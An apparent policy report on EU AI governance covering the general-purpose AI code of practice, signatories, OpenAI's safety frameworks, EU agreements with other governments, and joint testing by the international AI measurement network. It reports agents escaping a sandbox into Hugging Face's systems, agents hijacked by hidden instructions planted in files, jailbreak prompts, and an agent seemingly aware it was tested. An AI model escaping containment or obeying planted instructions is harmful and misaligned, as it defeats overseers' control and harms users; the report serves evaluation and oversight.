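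A provider that follows the code can still be found in breach of the AI Act. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the code does not bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Breaking the code is not in itself against the law, and the Commission can fine only breaches of the Act, although Article 101 requires it to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount.

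A company that doesn't sign the code can design its own methods, but it has to show the AI Office that they are "alternative adequate means" of meeting the same legal duties. Mätzler took the first information requests to mean that the Office expects providers that haven't signed to comply with the code's three chapters in another way, which would make the code the standard even for companies that rejected it.

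### Signatories and refusals

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, Euronews reported. The Commission's list had 28 names in April 2026 and 21 in September 2026. Eight names from the April list were missing in September, none of them a leading developer, and one was new. The September list included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe.

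OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign the code if the AI Board approved it, and described the code as a framework for complying with the Act. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with European governments. In the same post, it launched a programme to sell and build AI in Europe and ranked EU countries among its top markets for subscribers.

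Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. xAI must therefore show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025).

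Neither the first list of signatories nor the September 2026 list includes any Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Unlike Meta's reasoned refusal, their absence has several possible explanations. One is that a company that gives away its model weights and earns little in Europe has less to gain from legal certainty there.

The chairs and vice-chairs drafted the safety chapter assuming that only about five to 15 providers worldwide would have systemic-risk duties. The list of signatories includes most of the American companies likely to be in that group but none of the Chinese ones.

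### OpenAI's framework before and after signing

OpenAI is a useful case for judging whether the code changed conduct outside Europe, because it published one safety framework three months before it agreed to sign the code and another ten months after. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI had decided to handle persuasion separately, through measures such as its usage policies. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the public summary of the framework that the code requires.

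The new document covers the four risks that the code requires companies to cover, including harmful manipulation. Its definitions of cyber and weapons risks follow the code almost word for word, which is good evidence that they came from it. The document also makes OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the code and its board responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU. OpenAI would have had little reason to do this without the EU's rules, though it is unclear how far the subsidiary's board could restrain its American parent.

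Other parts of the new document come from California's law on frontier AI. The document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, figures that match the California law and don't appear in the code. It also serves as OpenAI's framework under that law, which requires developers to publish one. The code requires a public summary only where it helps to assess or reduce risks, so it isn't the only reason OpenAI published the document.

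Much of the rest is older than both sets of rules. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "for years" tested models before release, published reports on them, brought in outside testers and maintained a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI (2026) also wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the new framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations.

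In places the new framework seems to fall short of the code:

- The code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI has none in its public summary and calls its approach "exploratory".
- The code requires external evaluation unless an exception applies, but OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek outside input.
- Signatories must update the report on their most capable models every six months, unless an exception applies. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether an update is needed, and excuses itself if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The code has no such qualifier, and it also counts changes in a model's tendencies.

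The AI Office sees the unredacted framework, which may be stricter. Still, the code seems to have led OpenAI to add a new risk category, a European chain of responsibility and a reporting schedule, but there is much less sign that it made the company test any model more rigorously. Written safeguards can also fail in practice. The May 2026 document describes models running in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections "by default", but two months later OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems.

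Like OpenAI, other AI companies had already done much of this. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the code's safety measures with AI companies' public documents and finds precedents for most of them. American labs and Brussels therefore influenced each other. The precedents weaken the claim that the code changed what the leading companies do, but the code may still have made it harder for them to stop.

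There are some signs of wider use. The American evaluator METR (2025) published a template safety framework that follows the code's structure and that developers can adapt, which shows that people outside Europe find the code useful. In the month the code came out, Georgetown University's CSET suggested that the safety chapter, as a minimum standard, might indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide, but this was a forecast.

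### The problem of self-declaration

The safety chapter does rely on self-declaration, as the civil society groups complained in the open letter that Uuk summarised. The company sets the tiers, runs most of the tests, chooses the external evaluators and writes the justification for going ahead. An over-optimistic company could complete every step and still release a dangerous model.

Defenders of the code can answer that regulators of aircraft and medicines also start from what the manufacturer submits. Such a system depends on someone being able to catch false or careless statements, and the code helps with that. Random samples let the AI Office see whether a model really failed a test or just refused to answer. The company must keep detailed records of its evaluations for at least ten years. Outside evaluators can publish their findings, and one sign of a healthy risk culture under the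 code is that employees can take concerns to the authorities without retaliation. The Commission can also test a model itself and fine a company for misleading answers.

I think this answer is right about the design of the code, but it works only if somebody does the checking.

When the chairs and vice-chairs finished the text, they urged the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, but a year later the unit had just over 40. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years, which would give the same staff many more reports to read unless the Commission narrowed the rules to the most capable models.

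## The European Commission's AI agreements with other governments

The AI Act gives the Commission power over companies that sell models in Europe, but not over other governments. The Commission needs their consent to run tests with a foreign institute or set a shared definition of a serious incident, and it has sought that consent mainly through non-binding agreements. In 2026, its president also joined national leaders in calling for global oversight.

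### The arrangement with Singapore

In November 2024, the Commission and Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety. It paired the AI Office with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that tests AI systems but does not regulate them. Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) describes the arrangement as an important result of the Digital Partnership that the EU and Singapore signed in 2023.

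The two sides agreed to share information and best practices on the safety of general-purpose models, test and evaluate models jointly, develop tools and benchmarks, work on standards, and research safe and trustworthy AI. They also agreed to compare views on where the technology was heading, and could add other topics later.

Joint testing is probably the most demanding item on the list. If two institutes put the same questions to the same model and get different scores, they have to find out whether the cause is the translation, the software around the model, or the way each team grades the answers. After that, each can rely more on the other's results. Exchanging information takes much less effort and can mean as little as a couple of video calls a year.

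The arrangement with Singapore is not binding, so neither side has a legal remedy if the other never runs a test. It also doesn't extend the AI Act to Singapore, and a good test result from the Singaporean institute doesn't exempt a developer from any duty in Europe.

EU law limits what the AI Office can share. Much of what the Office knows about advanced models comes from companies' confidential reports. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have an adequate confidentiality arrangement with it. Singapore's institute is not a regulator, so the Office probably couldn't send it OpenAI's unredacted safety framework even if both wanted to. The Office can still share its methods, its own research and anything companies agree to release.

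Little documented work has come from the arrangement. By early December 2026, the AI Office and the Singaporean institute did not appear to have published any test, benchmark or report together without other partners. Both have taken part in the Network's joint tests, but those tests involved several other countries and would probably have gone ahead without the arrangement. Their staff may have learned a good deal from each other in private, but outsiders would find that hard to check.

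The weak legal form partly results from the EU's own treaties, under which the Council, made up of member states' governments, normally concludes international agreements. In 1991 the Commission signed an agreement with the United States on cooperation between their antitrust authorities. France challenged it, and in 1994 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to conclude such an agreement alone. In 2016 the Court annulled the Commission's signature of a non-binding text with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it. The Commission can still sign working arrangements on technical matters, but it needs the member states' backing for anything that amounts to a policy decision.

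The Council later approved the antitrust agreement with the United States, so a binding deal between regulators is possible if governments want one. The EU and Singapore also signed a binding digital trade agreement in May 2025, but neither has proposed anything similar for testing advanced models.

### Digital Partnerships and trade councils

The EU has looser agreements with several other governments. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková et al., 2026) maps its AI cooperation with twelve countries. EU institutions work with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada through Digital Partnerships, which are political declarations that list several digital subjects for cooperation, including AI. Ministers meet from time to time to review progress. With India, the EU uses a forum called the Trade and Technology Council. Its council of the same name with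 the United States is no longer active.

| Partner and agreement | Date | Legal form | AI safety content | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, administrative arrangement | November 2024 | Working arrangement, not binding | Information exchange, joint tests, benchmarks, standards, research | No published work by the two bodies alone |
| Singapore, Digital Partnership | February 2023 | Political declaration, not binding | Trustworthy AI, among other digital subjects | The 2024 arrangement on AI safety |
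| Japan, Digital Partnership | May 2022 | Political declaration, not binding | Safe and ethical uses of AI, among other digital subjects | Ministerial meetings, but no known bilateral safety test |
| South Korea, Digital Partnership | November 2022 | Political declaration, not binding | Exchanges on AI rules and high-risk uses | Ministerial meetings, but no known bilateral safety test |
| Canada, Digital Partnership | November 2023 | Political declaration, not binding | AI, among other digital subjects | A memorandum on AI in December 2025, largely about adoption and infrastructure |
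| India, Trade and Technology Council | 2022 | Political forum, not binding | Trustworthy AI | A 2025 agreement between the AI Office and India's national AI programme to deepen cooperation |
| United States, Trade and Technology Council | 2021, now inactive | Political forum, not binding | Risk management and methods of evaluation | A joint roadmap in 2022 and a shared list of AI terms in 2023 |

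The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, now inactive, produced the most concrete results on AI safety. In December 2022, the EU and the United States published a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating AI and managing its risks. The next year they published agreed definitions of 65 terms, which help because regulators can't compare test results if they mean different things by a word like "robustness". At the council's last meeting, in April 2024, the two sides announced a dialogue between the AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute.

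The council stopped meeting after the change of administration in Washington, and its founding texts did not oblige either side to continue. According to Blablová and colleagues, the Commission said in April 2026 that it was in talks with Washington about a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets. If that dialogue starts, disputes between the two sides over how the EU regulates American technology companies may leave less time for AI safety.

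Safety is a small part of what the EU gets from these relationships. Blablová and colleagues find that cooperation gives the EU computing power, capital and advanced AI systems that it lacks at home. Health and life sciences are the largest area of joint research. Blablová and colleagues conclude that the EU is a sought-after partner, with strengths in public supercomputers, skilled staff and regulation. Their findings are decent evidence that other governments want to work with Europe on AI, but much weaker evidence that they want to adopt its approach to safety.

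A foreign government that finds the Commission slow or demanding can also turn to a member state such as France or Germany. Blablová and colleagues find that France, Germany and Poland do the most AI diplomacy of their own. Outside the EU, India, Canada and the United Arab Emirates have the most AI agreements with member states. The EU itself has been negotiating a Strategic Partnership Agreement with the Emirates since December 2025, which would cover AI among other areas.

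### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models, Mythos and Fable, over national security concerns, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. Anthropic and its partners had said that Mythos could search vast amounts of code on its own, find unknown security flaws and combine them into an attack. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. The EU was negotiating access to Mythos for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, when the US authorities stepped in.

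Commission President Ursula von der Leyen responded on 17 June at the G7 summit in Evian, France. She told G7 leaders and technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that the EU and the United States needed to be "strong partners" in AI. She argued that both would benefit if Europeans could safely use the best models, because the two used each other's trusted technology and had interconnected financial systems. No agreement gave the EU a right to access, so she appealed to shared interests. A Commission spokesman said that EU officials, including some from ENISA, would meet Anthropic in San Francisco the next day.

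ENISA eventually got access and was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. The EU had been dealing with the company directly, and none of the partnerships in the table played any visible part.

An active council with Washington might have given the Commission earlier warning or a contact, but it would not have given the EU a right to the model. Digital Partnerships and trade councils promise cooperation on subjects but don't oblige a government to let its companies keep supplying a product. Even a binding agreement might not have secured access, because trade agreements usually contain an exception for national security, the reason the US authorities gave. A more modest clause might apply despite that exception, such as a promise to give notice before cutting off access or to consult on exemptions for a partner's cyber defence agency.

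The AI Act would not have helped much either. The Commission's powers had not yet taken effect in June, and the Act is designed for companies that supply models in Europe and resist scrutiny. Taking a model off the European market would not help when the complaint is that Europeans can't get it. If the US ordered a company to withhold a model and the EU ordered it to open the model for inspection, the company would have to disobey one of them, and an American company would probably obey its own government.

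Blablová and colleagues conclude from the episode that the United States is both Europe's main AI partner and its largest potential strategic vulnerability, because it supplies the computing power, models and business software on which European companies rely. Almost every AI infrastructure project in Europe uses Nvidia's hardware. They recommend that cooperation complement Europe's own capabilities rather than replace them. Europe has some leverage because it leads in the photolithography equipment that chipmakers need, but restricting exports of that equipment would also hurt European companies and Europe's chip supply.

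The restriction also matters for safety. If only American agencies and companies can examine the most capable models, the AI Office has to rely on their word about what the models can do. Its staff cannot check a developer's claims without access to the models, which the Singapore arrangement cannot provide because Singapore doesn't control them either.

### The September call for control of frontier models

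In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a one-page statement by heads of government, presidents and foreign ministers. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started the call, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The Commission therefore supported a call that it didn't start and that came partly from Norway, which isn't in the EU.

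The text, which President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full, refers to the recent incidents in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and into real-world systems. It then addresses a request to each of three groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
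- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

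The first request is ambiguous because it asks companies to adopt mandatory testing, but the call doesn't ask governments to pass a law requiring it. The third goes further than anything in the Commission's bilateral agreements, because verification would mean checking whether companies or states are doing what they say. But it asks UN members only to "explore" an institution. The call includes no thresholds, budget or date.

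Signing the call was easy for the Commission because EU law already requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The call is therefore mostly a request for other governments to do something similar, which is useful to the Commission because it wants to spread its approach. The second request also gives regional organisations an explicit role in coordinating standards and incident reports, which international statements on AI often leave to states.

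The number of signatories varies by source. The version that Stubb's office published on 21 September lists 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, plus von der Leyen. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, since the statement was open to further endorsements, or the higher figure may count Finland twice.

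Eight of the 20 countries are EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Von der Leyen signed the text, but most EU governments, including those of France, Italy and Poland, had not signed it at launch. Although the text was drafted in Northern Europe, its signatories outside the EU include Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

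The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc pointed out. The American and Chinese absences matter most because companies from those two countries make most of the world's leading models. Existing partnerships with the EU were a poor predictor of who would sign, since Canada and Singapore did but Japan, South Korea and India did not.

### The Paris Declaration

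On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI and security that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also known as the Paris Declaration. Both governments and companies signed it. The declaration sets out commitments in three areas, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text.

The signatories agree to build a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. The risks they single out are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they follow through, this could be the most useful part of the declaration, because researchers elsewhere could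 then compare results that companies now report in different ways.

On responsibility, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices, and to have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

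The signatories commit to sharing information about incidents and to early warning systems, but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments make a firmer promise to provide secure channels for whistleblowers.

The Paris text is weaker on testing than the September call. It no longer calls pre-deployment testing "mandatory", and it asks for outside evaluation only where appropriate. This may be because the companies had to agree to the text. The EU's code of practice, which several of them had signed, is also stricter than the Paris text on external evaluation. The promise about shutdowns is more notable because OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a text that covers training and internal use, even though lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies before a model reaches the market. Their signatures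 don't settle that dispute, but they make it harder for either company to argue that outsiders have no legitimate interest in what happens inside a lab.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the declaration set no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked enforcement power. The declaration also has no deadlines and no procedure for deciding whether a signatory has kept its commitments. Readers in 2027 will be able to check whether the repository exists, but will find it much harder to judge whether a company supported evaluation "where appropriate".

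#### Who signed in Paris

The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI and Domyn) and four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. Stanciuc's count of countries and companies matches this list. The Dutch version, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI, which makes nine countries and nine companies.

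The three extra countries may have signed late, because the Canadian page says the declaration was still open and the list was being updated. But the Dutch government may instead have confused attending the meeting with signing the declaration. Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) names the eight countries whose leaders joined Macron at the meeting, and together with France, these are exactly the nine countries on the Dutch list. The safest count is the six countries and nine companies on both lists.

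The European Commission is on neither list. The French communiqué names two international organisations among the participants, the UN and the OECD, but not the Commission. The Commission therefore appears not to have signed, although three EU member states did.

This need not reflect a disagreement about substance, since von der Leyen had endorsed firmer language in September. The Commission may also have been wary of making joint commitments with OpenAI and Anthropic while it was questioning both about their incidents. But the result is awkward for a body whose mandate is to promote the EU's approach abroad. The text refers to safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. It cites the G7's Hiroshima process, the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the September call, but neither the AI Act nor the code of practice. The Network is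 the only testing body it names.

The published texts also differ. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both list verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version omits the word. It may just be an earlier draft, but the difference matters because verification is the part of any agreement that would let outsiders check compliance.

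The Paris meeting did not widen the coalition much. Every country on the shorter list except France had already signed the September call. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

### Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed a permanent body. In September, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his international counterparts about an organisation to tackle AI safety and was working with the G7 (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The proposed body became known as the Technology Stability Board. On 3 December, Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that such a board needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*,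 2026). At that point it was still a proposal and had no founding text.

The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired it from 2011 to 2018. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and its members include the United States, China and the European Commission. It monitors risks, coordinates standards and reviews whether members apply them, but its decisions are not legally binding.

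If Canada follows that model, the Commission could sit on the new board in its own right, alongside states. It would be one of the few members with a law that lets it demand information from AI companies. However, financial regulators in most of the financial board's member countries already had legal powers over banks before they began to coordinate. Many governments have no comparable powers over AI developers, so an AI board would have less to coordinate at first.

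The September call is for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene states, which fits the idea without naming it. The Canadian proposal, however, started with the G7, which is smaller than the UN and can move faster but excludes China and almost all developing countries. Uuk reported in November that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain had asked EU leaders in an open letter to back the board. The request suggests they did not think the EU's support was already secure.

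### The American objection

The United States has objected in principle to international regulation of AI since before the 2026 incidents. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and he complained that foreign governments were tightening their rules on American technology companies. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He argued that countries should cooperate as sovereign nations, not through a global bureaucracy.

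A year later, when the September call came out during the UN General Assembly, the United States was still "rejecting any push to regulate the technology", according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for the American view. Most of the leading developers are American, so Washington can act on them directly and faster than an international board could. In June, it had Anthropic block access to its models. An international body might also give rival governments a say over American technology, or information about it, while China either did not join or joined and did not comply. And some of the governments asking for global rules have no leading AI companies, so they would bear little of the burden.

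But the June order also shows why this argument is weak from a European point of view. The United States does restrict advanced AI when it thinks its own security is at stake, so the disagreement is more about who decides than about whether governments should control these models. American decisions need not take European interests into account, and the June order interrupted talks on giving a European agency a tool for defence.

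The Commission's main argument for these agreements is that AI risks cross borders. Virkkunen has warned that incidents such as the one at Hugging Face are often international and likely to recur, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. The Commission also argues that fierce competition is leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing. A single government might hesitate to slow its own companies for fear of falling behind, and a common rule would reduce that fear. This is a good argument for an agreement that includes both the United States and China, but a weaker one for a smaller agreement, which would restrain only the companies whose governments had signed.

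In November, the Commission renewed its push for a global pact. It had so far failed to win over President Trump, but the Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance of AI, although it would take time.

The new Congress can hold hearings, fund testing and pass laws that might bring American rules closer to Europe's, but the president can veto those laws, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress also can't sign a global pact while the White House is opposed, because the president conducts negotiations with other countries. A treaty also needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

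Virkkunen said the Commission was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The G20 may have become more promising since December, when Britain took over its presidency from the United States. Stanciuc reported in September that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. The EU has its own seat, and China is also a member. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States can still block a deal.

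## The international network of AI testing institutes

The United States rejects international regulation of AI, but it belongs to the Network, in which governments compare how they test AI models. The members are the EU's AI Office and institutes from nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network runs joint tests and writes guidance on testing. It cannot order a company to hand over a model, and no member has to accept another member's results.

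### Membership and mission

Gina Raimondo, then US secretary of commerce, announced the Network at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the statement behind it and were potential members, but the US government confirmed in September that Kenya would take the last of the ten initial places, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). France is therefore the only EU country with its own seat.

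Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It qualifies each one with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can withhold its test results without breaking a commitment. The statement contains no voting rules or budget.

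The United States was the network's first chair. At the launch, governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, but the EU was not among the listed funders. The US government's share was to come from USAID, an aid agency that the Trump administration closed the following year. In November 2024, Hersey (2024) was already asking in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether doubts about the US institute's future would hamper the cooperation.

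### Dropping "safety" from the name

In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the American standards agency NIST. Britain had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

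The UK government's explanation, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, was that the Network's priorities had evolved and that the science of testing had to keep pace with the technology. British officials also linked testing to public trust, and trust to the adoption of AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives an American account that is more openly about national interest. It says CAISI takes part to further practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

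Members may have dropped "safety" from the name because the word had become politically awkward, especially in Washington, and the timing fits that explanation. The 2024 mission statement is largely about reducing harm, whereas the British announcement uses "safety" only when it gives the old name. But "measurement" also describes the joint tests fairly well, since they had been about methods from the start. A neutral name may also have made it easier for the United States to stay, and the Network would be much weaker without the country where most of the leading developers are based.

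The work members choose shows the network's priorities better than its name does. In two of their three joint exercises before the name change, members tested whether models would help with crimes or leak private data. The guidance they published afterwards is mostly about measuring what models can do. This suggests that the network has moved somewhat away from safety in practice, though members plan to work on agents next.

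### The first two joint tests

Joint tests help institutes find out whether they get the same result from the same model and, if not, why. The Network has published reports on three. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to establish what each member did, and found no further joint tests by October 2026.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint testing exercise before the San Francisco meeting. The network's report, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, calls it a "proof-of-concept". The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether its claims went beyond the text it was given. The US institute ran a knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.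 The main lesson was that small differences in method could affect the results. The report doesn't name any contribution from the AI Office or the other six members.

Singapore led the second exercise, which began in February 2025. Japan co-led the language tests, and Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) gives the full results of the language tests. The testers translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages, including French and Telugu, and put them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model out of its safety rules. Singapore tested every language with its own software, Moonshot. Japan and Australia repeated the tests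 in Japanese and Mandarin on different computing set-ups.

A third AI model graded the answers, and staff at the institutes then graded them by hand. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm. By the human grades, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The report does not identify which model got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15 points, and were weakest against jailbreaks. Surprisingly, English did worse than several other languages on privacy.

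The comparison between human and AI grading was probably more useful than these scores. The AI grades differed from the human ones on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help, and the AI grader did not flag the harm. An institute that relied on AI grading would therefore have reported different scores from one that used people, and the size of the difference would have depended on the language.

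The right answer can also depend on national law. Canadian staff pointed out that one copyright prompt concerned T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A model that helps someone copy the poem may be assisting infringement in one member country but not in another.

Vij and colleagues caution that they used a single run for each language and that most languages had few annotators. The AI Office joined the discussions and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model.

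### Agents that leak data and commit fraud

The third exercise, published in July 2025, is the largest so far. It focused on agents, which are models that can plan and use tools such as email or a web browser. Every member except the United States took part. The aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what the testers did and found.

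Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its staff gave 156 tasks to two agents, a larger closed model (A) and a smaller open-weight one (B), in English and eight other languages. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to get wrong, like posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password.

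The tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved. Singapore ran the main tests, and each institute graded results in one to three languages. France also tested another model and a different grading prompt, while South Korea varied the model's size and settings. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks.

The agents did badly across the nine languages. Model A passed an average of 46% of tasks, ranging from about 33% to 57% by language, and Model B passed an average of 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Seah and colleagues note that these rates are well below those in the February exercise, though the models and tasks were different.

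An agent could fail a task without doing anything unsafe, for example if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools. In English, the agents made execution errors in about 30% of the harmless tasks. Low ability can also make an agent look safer than it is. Both agents were harder to hijack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian staff who analysed the results suspected that the agents weren't good enough at Farsi to carry out the attacker's instructions. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it.

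Grading was harder too. Two AI graders read the full record of each agent's actions. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, the AI graders classified a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Human graders also disagreed with each other on borderline questions, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

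Translation added more noise. If someone translated a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail and make the agent look incompetent. For the Hindi version, Singapore's translators replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money. That made the task more realistic for Indian users but slightly different from the original.

Some agents also seemed to notice they were being tested. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number, complied and added that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly". This makes it hard to know what such an agent would do with a real application form.

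### The AI Office in the cybersecurity strand

The AI Office made its largest documented contribution to the Network in the cybersecurity strand of the same exercise. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the Office ran the evaluations with Britain, which led the strand, and Australia.

The three institutes tested two open-weight models, E and F, on hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden string of text. The puzzles came from two public benchmarks, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder tasks). Each model had ten attempts at a task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and tools for running commands and Python code. Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time, to see how this affected the score.

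The choice of benchmark affected success rates the most. In one set of runs with the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect overall.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. From the lowest to the highest setting, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's success rate barely changed. (The report's closing summary reverses the two models.) This is probably because Model F also had two other settings that limited randomness. Two institutes could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 but run rather different tests.

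Model E hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. Model E mostly repeated plans that had already failed, while Model F tended to stop early.

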